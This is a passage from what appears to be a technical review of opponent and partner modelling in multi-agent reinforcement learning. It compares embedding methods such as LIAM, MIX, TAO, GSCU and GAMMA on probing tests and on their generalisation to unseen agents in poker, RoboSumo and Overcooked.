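Over many episodes, the decoder predicted both the ego agent's colour and the partner's action correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after 10 steps. It predicted actions less accurately in foraging and predator-prey, where the other agents are often out of sight. High accuracy is less surprising here than with an ordinary probe, because LIAM trains the encoder to make these predictions possible. The ego agent also changed direction when the decoded colour changed, which is more interesting evidence,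 but this was a single episode. A stronger test would be to replace the embedding with one from an episode in which the ego agent had a different colour, and check whether the agent walks to the other landmark.

### Probing CLAM and MIX during an episode

Ma and colleagues tested whether CLAM's embeddings help predict actions, even though CLAM isn't trained to predict them. They trained one small network to predict the predators' actions from the embedding and the ego agent's current observation, and another to predict them from the observation alone.

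| Step of the episode | Accuracy with the embedding | Accuracy with the observation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 10 | About 50% | Below 50% |
| 20 | Nearly 65% | Below 50% |
| After 30 | Above 70% | Below 50% |

Both predictors start at chance accuracy, which is 20% with five actions. The predictor that sees only the current observation improves slightly over the first ten steps, then stops improving. Adding the embedding clearly helps, but this comparison doesn't establish why. The embedding summarises the whole episode so far, while the observation-only predictor has no memory, so the gain could come from knowing the predators' habits or from knowing where they were a few steps ago. Giving the observation-only predictor the index of the predators' policy would separate these explanations. Any remaining advantage of the embedding would have to come from information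 about the episode, such as the predators' earlier positions.

Ma and colleagues' policy classifier also did far better than chance, with 60 per cent accuracy within 10 steps compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Yet the cluster ratio of 0.89 at step 10 suggests hardly any separation. Both can be true because the ratio includes differences in every direction of the embedding space, while a classifier can rely on the few directions that distinguish the policies. This also explains how masking could improve the classifier's accuracy at that stage without changing the ratio.

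Unlike the CLAM test, the MIX test includes an untrained encoder for comparison. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether an encoder trained to predict the ego agent's rewards also learns to distinguish opponents. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes and tested it on 400 others, using the output of the reward encoder, the combined MIX embedding, and the output of an untrained encoder of the same design. In Kuhn poker, predator-prey and foraging, the classifier identified the opponent from both trained embeddings well above chance, and consistently better than from the untrained encoder.

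In Kuhn poker, the classifier stayed near chance when it used embeddings from an untrained encoder, so its accuracy with the trained encoder came almost entirely from training. This makes sense because the opponents differ only in how often they bluff and call. An encoder has to track these choices over many hands, which a random network is unlikely to do. In a game with movement, the differences between opponents are presumably easier to see in the ego agent's observations, and even a random network preserves some of them.

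The probe doesn't show whether the reward encoder stores the opponent's identity or the best response to it. In Kuhn poker, opponents fall into six regions, and the best response is the same for all opponents within a region. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained against six opponents, apparently one from each region, so identifying the opponent also identifies the best response. With several opponents per region, one could train a probe to predict the region and test it on opponents left out of training. The probe should then do worse on an encoder that only learned to tell the opponents apart than on one that learned what determines the best response.

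### Naming agents and predicting payoffs

Wang and colleagues tested for several kinds of information in the same embeddings. They compared their contrastive encoder with the hybrid method of Grover and colleagues on four games: Kuhn poker; Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting; Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice; and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. For each game, they created 1,000 networks with random weights to serve as players. They used 500 to train the encoders and the other 500 for the tests.

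In the identification test, a linear classifier was trained on five recordings of each of the 500 test agents and then named the agent in five new recordings of each. Guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier was also tested, with only one known recording per agent.

| Game | Five recordings: contrastive | Five recordings: hybrid | One recording: contrastive | One recording: hybrid |
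|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 47.9% | 25.7% | 33.1% | 18.2% |
| Leduc poker | 57.8% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 17.2% |
| Liar's Dice | 89.5% | 76.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 97.5% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 91.1% |

Agents could be identified more accurately from the contrastive embeddings than from the hybrid ones in every game, although the difference was very small in phantom tic-tac-toe. The two methods did about equally well on a coarser test of an agent's general style. For the two poker games, a classifier placed each agent in one of five levels of aggression, based on how often it bet or raised. Its accuracy in Kuhn poker was 79.7 per cent with the contrastive embeddings and 75.3 per cent with the hybrid ones. In Leduc poker, the figures were 56.0 and 56.3 per cent.

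The ranking of the methods reversed when the task was to predict payoffs. Wang and colleagues trained one linear predictor to estimate an agent's average payoff against an opponent that acts at random, and another to estimate the payoff when two of the agents play each other. The table shows how much each method reduced the squared error compared with always predicting the average.

| Game | Random opponent: contrastive | Random opponent: hybrid | Two agents: contrastive | Two agents: hybrid |
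|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 71.1% | 72.4% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Leduc poker | 27.8% | 32.3% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Liar's Dice | 56.6% | 67.2% | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 9.0% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The hybrid embeddings did better in all eight comparisons, though some of the gaps are small for an experiment with three random seeds. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the contrastive embeddings identified the agent in 97.5 per cent of recordings but reduced the error against a random opponent by only 9 per cent. An embedding can evidently identify an agent without giving a linear predictor much information about how well that agent plays.

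Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the losses, because imitation trains the encoder to represent the action probabilities that determine payoffs. But the encoders also differ in architecture. The contrastive one is a transformer, while the hybrid one averages features of single steps. An agent's expected payoff is an average over many situations, so averaged features may suit a linear predictor whichever loss is used. Training both encoders with both losses would separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

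The test with two agents also measures less than it seems to. For agents $a$ and $x$, the predictor has the form

$$\hat{u}(a,x) = w_1 \cdot z_a + w_2 \cdot z_x + b.$$

The agent $a$ with the highest $w_1 \cdot z_a$ is always the predicted best response, whatever the opponent $x$. The predictor can learn that some agents are stronger than others, but not that paper beats rock and loses to scissors. It can still do well if payoffs depend mostly on general strength. In Kuhn poker, giving this kind of predictor both players' complete action probabilities reduced its error by 78.0 per cent, so most of the variation in payoffs did not depend on particular match-ups.

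A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. In Leduc poker, the same kind of list consists of 2,808 numbers and describes the policy completely, yet a linear predictor using it reduced the error against a random opponent by only 22.0 per cent, less than with either learned embedding of 128 numbers. The predictor couldn't extract the information as well from the list with the available examples.

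### Choosing a counter-strategy

Wang and colleagues tested whether embeddings help an agent do well by training a player that receives them. They used a third kind of embedding, learned together with a single network that can play every policy in a population. In Kuhn poker, a player that received the opponent's embedding earned 0.085, compared with 0.038 for one trained with random embeddings and a possible maximum of 0.179. In Leduc poker it earned 0.260, compared with 0.080 for random embeddings and a possible maximum of 0.924. These gains are uncertain because the scores with random embeddings varied across the three seeds by about as much as the gain in Kuhn poker and by somewhat less than the gain in Leduc. A linear predictor also used these embeddings to estimate the most that any player could win against each policy, and reduced the error by 19.3 per cent in Kuhn poker and 79.5 per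 cent in Leduc. The policies came from a different population, so the results aren't comparable with those for the contrastive and hybrid encoders.

For those two encoders, Wang and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require training a new player. They set aside 50 of the 500 test agents as new opponents and kept the other 450 as a library, with known payoffs for every pair. For each new opponent $x$, the task was to choose the library agent that would do best against it. They estimated the payoff of library agent $a$ as a weighted average of its known results:

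$$\hat{u}(a,x) = \sum_{j} w_j(x)\, u(a,j), \qquad \sum_j w_j(x) = 1.$$

The weight $w_j(x)$ increases with the similarity between the embeddings of library agent $j$ and the new opponent. Unlike the linear predictor, this method can recommend different responses to different opponents. If all the weights are equal, it always picks the agent with the best average payoff.

| How to choose the response | Liar's Dice | Leduc poker |
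|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.006 | −0.221 |
| Best average payoff | 0.343 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive embeddings | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| Oracle, which knows the true payoffs | 0.538 | 1.899 |

In Liar's Dice, the contrastive embeddings closed about 4 per cent of the gap between the best average choice and the oracle. They beat the best average choice on nine of ten random seeds, so the gain, though very small, is probably real. In Leduc, they closed about 1 per cent of the gap, and the difference was not statistically significant.

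Accurate identification would have been far more valuable if the opponents had been in the library. In Liar's Dice, a classifier identified the agent correctly 89.5 per cent of the time. If the ego agent could look up the best response to that agent, it would earn about 0.48 on average, even if it earned nothing when the classifier was wrong. Because none of the 50 opponents is in the library, the ego agent has to rely on agents that look similar, and these apparently don't have similar best responses.

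The hybrid embeddings gave almost exactly the same result as the best average choice. Their average cosine similarity in Liar's Dice was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so every library agent received nearly the same weight. The similarity measure may be the problem, because if all the embeddings share a large common component, their cosines will be close to 1 even when the remaining differences are informative. Those differences were enough to identify 76.6 per cent of recordings.

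Wang and colleagues therefore tried to learn a better similarity measure for Liar's Dice. They trained a linear map from the 128-dimensional embeddings to 64 dimensions, aiming to place two agents close together if their payoffs rose and fell together across opponents. On the library agents, the learned similarity correlated at 0.70 with the true similarity in payoffs. But choosing responses with it earned only 0.347, no better than the 0.351 from ordinary cosine similarity. They conclude that the embeddings themselves lack the necessary information.

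The result makes it less likely that cosine similarity was the only problem. However, the map has 8,192 adjustable weights and was fitted to only 450 agents. The correlation of 0.70 comes from those same agents, so it may reflect only peculiarities of theirs that don't carry over to the 50 new opponents. A nonlinear map might also recover information that a linear one can't.

The method of choosing responses could also be at fault. Averaging over library agents works only if the library contains agents that resemble the new opponent in the relevant way. Running the same procedure with true payoff similarity would help check this. If the score came close to the oracle's 0.538, the embeddings would be the likely problem, and training them on payoffs or rewards would be an obvious remedy. If the score stayed near 0.35 even with true payoff similarity, the test would reveal little about what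 the embeddings contain.

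## How well embeddings work on unseen agents

For a new agent, the encoder has to produce an embedding that reflects how the agent plays, and the ego policy has to act well on a vector it may never have received in training. In Wang and colleagues' Liar's Dice experiment, the encoder had not been trained on any of the opponents. Its embeddings still distinguished most of them, but barely helped to choose a response.

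### How the encoder and the policy can fail separately

Suppose the ego agent trains with Ben and Cal, two of the earlier Kuhn poker players. Ben bluffs with 20 per cent of his jacks and taps with his right hand, while Cal bluffs with 50 per cent and taps with his left. When the ego agent holds a queen, it should call a bet if the opponent bluffs with more than a third of its jacks, and fold otherwise. The new opponents described below call with a queen as often as Ben and Cal do.

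First, suppose a perfect encoder outputs the opponent's bluffing rate. The ego policy learns to fold when the rate is 0.2 and to call when it is 0.5. Training doesn't determine what it does in between, so it might switch from folding to calling at 0.45. A new opponent, Eva, bluffs with 40 per cent of her jacks. The encoder correctly outputs 0.4, but the ego agent folds and ends up with 0.033 fewer chips per hand than if it had called.

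Even with a perfect policy, the ego agent can choose the wrong action if its encoder outputs 0.2 for anyone who taps with the right hand and 0.5 for anyone who taps with the left. This encoder works for Ben and Cal, and tapping is much easier to observe than bluffing. But Finn, another new opponent, taps with his left hand and bluffs with only 20 per cent of his jacks. The encoder outputs 0.5, so the ego agent calls, which would be right against a player who bluffed with 50 per cent of his jacks. Against Finn, calling costs 0.067 chips per hand compared with folding.

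The loss in winnings doesn't reveal which network was at fault. If the encoder trains first, as in the method of Grover and colleagues, one can find out by giving the two networks different training populations:

| Did the encoder train on the agent? | Did the ego policy train with it? | Likely cause of a low return |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The policy can't use the new embedding |
| No | Yes | The embedding lacks information about the agent |
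| No | No | Either |

LIAM, CLAM and TransAM train the encoder and the policy on the same episodes, so an agent that is new to one is normally new to the other.

A long embedding and a small training population make the policy's task harder. The first layer of the ego policy typically computes $W_o o + W_z z + b$ from the observation $o$ and the embedding $z$. Under plain gradient descent, every update to $W_z$ is a sum of terms of the form $\delta z^\top$, where $z$ is a training embedding and $\delta$ is an error signal. If part of a new embedding is orthogonal to all the training embeddings, these updates don't change how the layer responds to that part, so the layer still multiplies it by its random initial weights. Five opponents with one fixed embedding each span at most five dimensions of a 100-dimensional embedding space. Embeddings vary from episode to episode, so training covers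 more directions than that, but many of them only sparsely.

### Predicting the results of new wrestlers' matches

In RoboSumo, the hybrid encoder of Grover and colleagues separated new wrestlers as cleanly as known ones. But the classifier that predicted match results from its embeddings fell from 73 per cent accuracy with known wrestlers to 56 per cent with new ones. The classifiers that used embeddings trained with the other two losses each dropped by 11 percentage points.

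The classifier, a network with three hidden layers, had much the same problem as an ego policy, because its input included vectors from outside its training data. With known wrestlers in new pairings, it could learn from other matches that embeddings in a certain region belong to a strong wrestler. The embeddings of new wrestlers may lie in regions that the classifier was not trained on, so it has not learned what they mean, even if the encoder keeps them well apart.

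The test on new wrestlers used only 100 matches, ten between each pair of five wrestlers, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Imitation's four-point lead over the other two losses could easily be chance. The hybrid's 17-point drop is about three standard errors, and the 11-point drops are about two. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten matches between the same two wrestlers are not independent. If draws were rare, random guessing would be right about half the time, and 56 per cent would be hardly any better.

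### Wrestling against new opponents

Grover and colleagues then trained ego agents with PPO against five of the 25 wrestlers, validated them on another five, and tested them on five more. The baseline agent had no embedding or memory, but had as many parameters as the other ego agents. Those agents received an embedding of the opponent, made from either live play or old recordings.

The agents with embeddings won more often than the baseline only against the five test opponents, and the hybrid embedding gave the best results. Each type of agent was trained three times.

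Grover and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the ego agents used the embeddings during play. They gave the ego agent the embedding of a different, randomly chosen opponent in one, and a vector of zeros in the other. Performance fell in both cases, so the embeddings did more than make training easier. The zeros lowered performance more than the wrong embedding did, presumably because the wrong embedding at least resembled the vectors from training. Grover and colleagues note that the zero vector lies outside the range the policy had trained on.

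The encoder may have already seen the five test opponents. Grover and colleagues present only their next experiment as a test of strong generalisation in reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the encoder had never seen the agents in it. This suggests that it had seen the five test opponents. If so, the first experiment tested only whether the ego policy could use embeddings it had not trained with.

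In the next experiment, the newly trained ego agents wrestled each other. Each number below is the percentage of matches that the row agent won against the column agent.

| | No embedding | Imitation | Triplet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embedding | 51 | 44 | 36 | 32 |
| Imitation | 55 | 49 | 55 | 36 |
| Triplet | 62 | 44 | 50 | 42 |
| Hybrid | 67 | 61 | 57 | 48 |

The agent with the hybrid embedding beat each of the other three agents more often than it lost to them, winning 62 per cent of its matches on average. The agents with imitation and triplet embeddings each won 49 per cent, and the agent without an embedding won 37 per cent. Grover and colleagues describe the margin as not very large.

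The evaluation used five runs of 50 matches per pair. If each percentage comes from all 250 matches, its standard error is about 3 points, which is small enough to support most of the ranking. But two agents of the same type can also turn out differently because of their random starting points, and the matrix doesn't measure that variation. The controls with zeros and swapped embeddings covered only the original opponents, so the agents with embeddings may have won these matches partly because they had become better wrestlers in general.

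These opponents were also new only in a limited sense, because all the wrestlers had the same four-legged body and had learned by PPO. The four ego agents had also trained against the same five opponents. The experiments are good evidence that embeddings can help with a new agent that is similar to those seen in training.

### Talking to new listeners

The test in ParticleWorld, where listeners have learned different message codes, gives clearer results. Grover and colleagues trained speakers with six listeners, used four other listeners to select the best version of each speaker, and tested that version with another four. They repeated the training from five random starting points. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The baseline lost reward with new listeners, and the last column shows how much of that loss each embedding recovered.

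| Speaker | Training listeners | New listeners | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embedding | −11.66 | −18.99 | – |
| Imitation | −11.68 | −17.75 | 17% |
| Triplet | −11.68 | −17.68 | 18% |
| Hybrid | −11.77 | −17.20 | 24% |

About three quarters of the loss remained even with the hybrid embedding. Some of it may have occurred because the four test listeners were harder to direct than the six in training, rather than because they were unfamiliar. Grover and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages.

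The triplet loss separated the new listeners best, but the hybrid led to higher rewards. All the embeddings separated the listeners poorly, with cluster ratios above 0.8, yet such embeddings can still contain information a speaker can use.

The choice of listeners also made the task easier. Grover and colleagues first tried to train a speaker with all 28 listeners, but none of the methods learned anything useful. They then kept the 14 listeners with the best rewards in pre-training, so the speakers had to cope with new listeners, but only competent ones. Training with more varied listeners is an obvious way to prepare a speaker for a new one, and in this game the embeddings were not enough to make such training work.

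### Methods tested only on familiar policies

The main evidence for LIAM, CLAM and TransAM comes from tests against policies they had trained with. Papoudakis and colleagues paused LIAM's training every 1,000 episodes and ran 100 test episodes against policies from the same set of ten used in training. Their larger experiment, with 100 partners in double speaker-listener, also used the same partners for training and testing. Ma and colleagues used a fixed set of ten policies in each of CLAM's environments. For TransAM, Wallace and colleagues drew the other agents' policies from a fixed set and reported no test on policies outside it.

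The test episodes were new, with new starting positions, so the ego agent could not rely on memorising whole games. It could still have succeeded by recognising which of ten familiar policies it faced and recalling a response to it. Ma and colleagues conclude from CLAM's accuracy in predicting actions that its embeddings help agents generalise across policies. Because all ten policies were familiar, the result supports this only in the sense that one ego agent can handle all ten. CLAM is intended for use with human partners, and a person who has never played with the agent is an unseen agent.

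LIAM's 100 partners each combine a way of sending messages with a way of moving. Papoudakis and colleagues could easily have tested generalisation by training LIAM on 80 of these combinations and testing it on the other 20. A method that recognised messages and movement separately should have done well, because it would have seen each part in training. The classifier CBAM should have done badly, because it has no label for a new combination.

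The lack of tests with new agents doesn't mean that these methods fail with them. Other researchers have since run such tests on LIAM, with mixed results. LIAM had no consistent advantage over PPO in the *JaxAHT* benchmark, which used only unfamiliar partners, but it did well in the poker experiment described below. These methods may still have difficulty with new agents. Jing, Li and colleagues argue in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* that learning from a fixed set of opponents leads to poor generalisation, and a test on the same set can't detect this.

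### MIX against new opponents

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX and competing methods on known and new opponents in three games. For Kuhn poker, they drew six new opponents at random, one from each of the six regions that require different responses.

On average over ten training runs, MIX and LIAM did best, as they had against the known opponents. This is only a mild test of strong generalisation. If the training opponents also cover all six regions, as they appear to, every new opponent requires a response the ego agent has already learned. The encoder is also most likely to misplace opponents near the boundary between two regions, where choosing the wrong response loses little because both earn nearly the same. For example, an ego agent that wrongly folds its queens against an opponent that bluffs with 36 per cent of its jacks loses only 0.013 chips per hand.

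Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the opponents in predator-prey and foraging with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. They trained the opponents one after another and could add a bonus for choosing actions that differed from the average of the earlier opponents. They created training and test sets with no bonus, a small bonus and a larger one.

| Game | Opponents' diversity | Result with new opponents |
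|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Fixed by design | MIX and LIAM best |
| Predator-prey | None, low and high | MIX level with the best or ahead |
| Foraging | None | OMG slightly ahead of MIX |
| Foraging | Low and high | MIX level with the best or ahead |

Returns generally fell for all the methods when the opponents were new, and the results became noisier. The baseline agent has no opponent model, so a misplaced embedding can't explain a fall in its returns. Either the agent's policy had specialised too much in the training opponents, or the new opponents were harder to play against. Comparing MIX's fall with the baseline's is therefore a better test of how well the embedding generalises than looking at MIX's fall alone.

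The experiment also can't show whether MIX's encoders or its policy generalised worse to the new opponents. The classifier that identified opponents from MIX's embeddings covered only opponents MIX had trained with. A similar test on the new opponents would show whether the encoders still distinguish between them. If the encoders did, the policy would be the more likely cause of any drop in performance that the baseline didn't share.

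MIX still outperformed the other methods when Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues shrank its encoders and tested it on new, highly diverse foraging opponents. Its advantage with new opponents therefore doesn't seem to depend on a larger network.

The diversity bonus rewards opponents for acting differently, whether or not the ego agent needs to respond differently. Two foragers that take different routes to the same food may count as diverse even though the ego agent can treat them alike. At each diversity setting, the same procedure produced both the training and test opponents. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did not train an ego agent on similar opponents and then test it on diverse ones, which would be closer to meeting an unfamiliar kind of agent. In the football game, all opponents follow one program, and there was no test on new ones.

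### Adapting from the latest games

TAO, the transformer method of Jing and colleagues, collects information about a new opponent over several games. It keeps the opponent's most recent trajectories, takes a stretch of consecutive steps from each, and joins the stretches into one sequence. The encoder produces one embedding per step, and a second transformer takes the whole sequence of embeddings as input when it chooses the ego agent's action. The weights stay fixed during play, and the ego agent adapts because the sequence comes to contain more of the current opponent's behaviour.

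Jing and colleagues tested TAO on known and new opponents in a small soccer game with rare rewards and in a three-player particle game with frequent ones. TAO adapted faster and performed better than the other methods, and its advantage was greatest with new opponents. The comparison was fairer than many because the other methods used the same network architecture.

The soccer test may suit TAO particularly well. One of the new players guards its goal but attacks in the same way as a player from the recordings. TAO's second transformer can attend to the steps in which this opponent has the ball, which resemble steps in the recordings, instead of relying on a single unfamiliar vector for the opponent. TAO could therefore do well by recombining known habits, which is useful but easier than responding to a habit that never occurred in training.

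Jing and colleagues also prove two theorems about TAO. The first shows that, under certain assumptions, TAO acts like posterior sampling, which picks a possible opponent at random according to its current probability and plays the best response to it. The second guarantees that TAO will come to recognise the opponent, but only if that opponent is in the recordings. For other opponents, Jing and colleagues hope that TAO will extrapolate from what it has learned.

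Posterior sampling can go badly wrong in that case. Suppose the only two known poker players bluff with 20 and 90 per cent of their jacks, and a new opponent bluffs with 50 per cent. Each time the new opponent gets a chance to bluff, the evidence shifts towards the 20 per cent player by

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 0.288 \text{ nats}$$

on average. After 20 such chances, the typical odds are more than 300 to 1 in favour of the 20 per cent player. The ego agent will then fold its queens, although it should call, and the mistake costs 0.083 chips per hand. More evidence only makes it more certain. The method finds the known player whose behaviour is most similar, and that player may require the opposite response.

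*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* addresses the policy's part of the problem. It describes a transformer with separate components for proposing responses, imitating the opponent and estimating the value of a state. During play, the ego agent uses all three to search through possible continuations before it moves. If the imitation is accurate for a new opponent, the search can find a response that the trained policy would have missed. If it is inaccurate, the ego agent will base its plan on wrong predictions of the opponent's moves.

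### Falling back on a cautious policy

An ego agent can also protect itself by relying less on its embedding when the embedding doesn't seem to help. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that a player who responds fully to a single estimate of the opponent's strategy can do very badly if the estimate is wrong. The estimate may rest on too few poker hands, or the opponent may have changed. For instance, a player who has been very conservative may realise that others have noticed and start to play aggressively.

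In Kuhn poker, the ego agent can instead play cautiously, using certain mixtures of bluffing and calling that lose exactly 1/18 of a chip (0.056) per hand against every opponent that avoids obviously bad moves. The table compares this cautious play with a policy that treats every opponent as Ann, who bluffs with 20 per cent of her jacks. Results are in chips per hand, and all the opponents call with a queen 60 per cent of the time.

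| Opponent's bluffing rate | Treat the opponent as Ann | Cautious policy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.033 | −0.056 | 0.033 |
| 50% | −0.067 | −0.056 | 0.017 |
| 90% | −0.200 | −0.056 | 0.133 |

Treating the opponent as Ann stops being the best response when the bluffing rate reaches 33 per cent, but it still does better than the cautious policy until the rate reaches about 47 per cent. A slightly wrong embedding can therefore still be worth using. For an opponent as different from Ann as the one in the last row, the cautious policy avoids most of the loss.

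Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*, build this choice into their method, GSCU. It has four parts:

1. Before play, GSCU learns embeddings of opponent policies.
2. It then trains one response policy that takes the embedding as input, instead of a separate response for each opponent.
3. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding and updates it with new evidence.
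4. A bandit algorithm chooses between the response policy, which tries to exploit the opponent, and a fixed conservative policy.

The third part of GSCU addresses the weakness of matching a new opponent to a known one. Its estimate for a player who bluffs half the time can lie between the embeddings of the players who bluff 20 and 90 per cent of the time. Training may not have prepared the response policy to act sensibly on that intermediate embedding, however. The fourth part limits the damage if the response policy fails.

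A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a few options and observes only the payoff of the option it chose. A standard version keeps a weight for each option and chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it chose option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and received a payoff $r$ between 0 and 1, it updates

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp(\kappa\, r / p_i),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the speed of learning. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the algorithm seldom tries options with low weights. Fu and colleagues use an adversarial bandit, which has a guarantee that holds even if the payoffs change in the worst possible way. This suits an opponent that changes its strategy. The guarantee concerns regret, the shortfall compared with the option that would have been better overall, and with standard algorithms the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

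The bandit responds to results, so there is no need to determine whether the encoder or the policy has failed. It also doesn't depend on the ego agent's estimate of its certainty, which can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar opponent, as in the example with odds of 300 to 1.

Learning from results takes time, however. If the outcome of a poker hand has a standard deviation of about 1.4 chips, the ego agent needs roughly 94 hands for the standard error of its average winnings to shrink to the size of the gap between −0.200 and −0.056. For the gap between −0.067 and −0.056, it needs about 16,000. The bandit will therefore correct large mistakes much sooner than small ones, which is the right order, but it can't protect the ego agent in a short first encounter.

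Fu and colleagues report that GSCU outperformed the best existing methods on common benchmarks with unknown and changing opponents. Their published code includes a Kuhn poker test against an opponent that adapts during play. This test covers agents that try to deceive and exploit the ego agent's model of them, a danger that Papoudakis and colleagues left to future work.

The cautious policy limits losses but gains nothing from a new opponent's mistakes. Against the player who bluffs with 90 per cent of its jacks, it earns 0.189 chips per hand less than the best response. It also works best in games like poker, where one player's loss is the other's gain and a strategy with a guaranteed result exists. In ParticleWorld, no message is safe with every listener, because a signal that sends one listener to the right landmark may send another to the wrong one. A speaker that doesn't know its listener's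 code has to find out what its messages mean to that listener.

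## How much the training population decides

Suppose every opponent in the training population bluffs with 20 per cent of its jacks. Encoding the bluffing rate in the embedding then doesn't reduce an action-prediction loss, doesn't help a contrastive loss separate opponents, and doesn't help explain differences in the ego agent's rewards. If the ego agent later meets an opponent that bluffs with half of its jacks, training won't have prepared the encoder or the policy for the difference. This is a reason to think that success with new agents depends more on the variety of the training population than on the loss.

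In *ROTATE*, Wang and Nativi (2025) criticise most methods for treating the training teammates as given, although the choice of teammates strongly affects how well an agent generalises to unfamiliar partners. Their method keeps generating teammates that expose the ego agent's current weaknesses. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the effect of the training partners on robustness as under-explored.

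The loss still determines which differences in the population the embedding keeps. A population that includes Ann, Ben and Cal shows both tapping and bluffing, but a small embedding trained to predict actions will mostly record the tapping. In Wang and colleagues' phantom tic-tac-toe experiments, two encoders trained on the same players identified them about equally well, but one was far better for predicting payoffs.

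Both positions can be true, since the training population can limit what an encoder learns while the loss determines how much of that it keeps. The disagreement is about which of the two limits current methods.

### Measuring the variety of a population

A large population can contain almost no variety. Wang and colleagues found that 1,000 networks with PyTorch's default random weights played Kuhn poker almost identically. For their main tests, they produced a much more varied set by using larger starting weights and adding a random preference for each action. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across players. It includes two trained populations, PSRO and NeuPL. PSRO repeatedly trains a new player to beat a mixture of earlier ones, while NeuPL uses one network to play many policies.

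| Source of the players | Payoff against a random player | Chance of passing first with a jack |
|---|---|---|
| Default starting weights | 0.124 ± 0.022 | 0.500 ± 0.023 |
| Wider starting weights | 0.081 ± 0.258 | 0.505 ± 0.311 |
| PSRO | 0.253 ± 0.096 | 0.386 ± 0.297 |
| NeuPL | 0.145 ± 0.096 | 0.832 ± 0.247 |

For a choice between two actions with average probabilities near one half, knowing the player lowers the prediction loss by about $2\sigma^2$ nats, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probability across players. For the jack decision, the reduction is 0.001 nats with the default weights and about 0.2 with the wider ones, nearly 200 times as much for the same game and loss function.

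Wang and colleagues also tested their contrastive encoder on PSRO players. It reduced the error in predicting payoffs against a random player by 20.4 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for the players with wider starting weights. Replacing it with the hybrid encoder changed the result for the second group by only 1.3 percentage points. Comparing these differences is a misleading way to judge whether the population matters more than the loss, because the PSRO players' payoffs varied less to begin with, leaving less for the encoder to explain. The remaining squared error was lower for the PSRO players, at 0.019 compared with 0.024.

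### Changing the partners and keeping the learner

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, offer more direct evidence. In their method, a language model describes different styles of play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. An ego agent learns to cooperate with these programs using PPO, with no loss term for modelling them.

In Overcooked, they varied the number of distinct training partners from one to eight. Every training pool had eight places, and copies filled the spare ones, so the amount of training stayed the same. They generated five populations of each size and tested the ego agents with scripted partners from outside the training pools. With one or two distinct training partners, every ego agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score was much higher, up to 39 on average.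 The average score over all test partners rose by 34 per cent when they added the fourth training partner and then levelled off.

They also compared their programs with populations from older methods, three of which appear again below:

- **Fictitious Co-Play (FCP)** trains several agents by self-play, each with a copy of itself, and keeps earlier versions as less skilled partners.
- **Maximum Entropy Population (MEP)** adds a bonus for variety in the population's actions.
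- **CoMeDi** adds agents that cooperate poorly with the existing ones, so that they adopt different conventions.

The FCP partners in Overcooked mostly fetched onions. Ego agents trained with them never put an onion in the pot themselves and scored nothing with at least one test partner. An embedding could have revealed that a partner wasn't fetching onions, but the ego policy had never learned to fetch them itself.

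Training with the language model's partners gave the best worst-case score in all four games, but the margin in foraging was small, at 0.76 compared with 0.73 for FCP. The comparison may also have favored them, because the test partners were hand-written programs, which may resemble other programs more than they resemble trained networks.

Besides having varied descriptions, the training partners need to behave as described. When Teiletche and colleagues trained a network for each description instead of writing a program, the partners behaved as described in 43 per cent of test episodes, compared with 66 per cent for the programs. Ego agents trained with the networks did worse in all four games than those trained with the programs.

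### GAMMA: sampling new partners from an embedding space

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use policy embeddings to enlarge a population. Their method, GAMMA, has four steps:

1. Record games among the members of a population.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. The encoder turns a partner's trajectory into 16 numbers, and the decoder predicts the partner's next action from these numbers and the partner's own history.
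3. At the start of each training episode, draw 16 new numbers from the prior and let the decoder play as the partner.
4. Train the ego agent with these partners by PPO.

LIAM discards its decoder after training, whereas GAMMA keeps its decoder to generate partners. GAMMA's ego agent receives no embedding and has to adapt through its own recurrent memory. If the population includes one player who bluffs with 20 per cent of their jacks and another who bluffs with 50 per cent, the decoder might produce one who bluffs with 35 per cent, but it has no basis for producing a habit absent from the recordings.

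Liang and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, who played one-minute games of Overcooked with each agent in random order. The Counter Circuit kitchen had only onions, while Multi-strategy Counter also had tomatoes, so a wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. The table shows average scores for ego agents trained with each population directly and with GAMMA. In the last row, the training partner was a model that imitated recorded human players.

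| Training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Imitated people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

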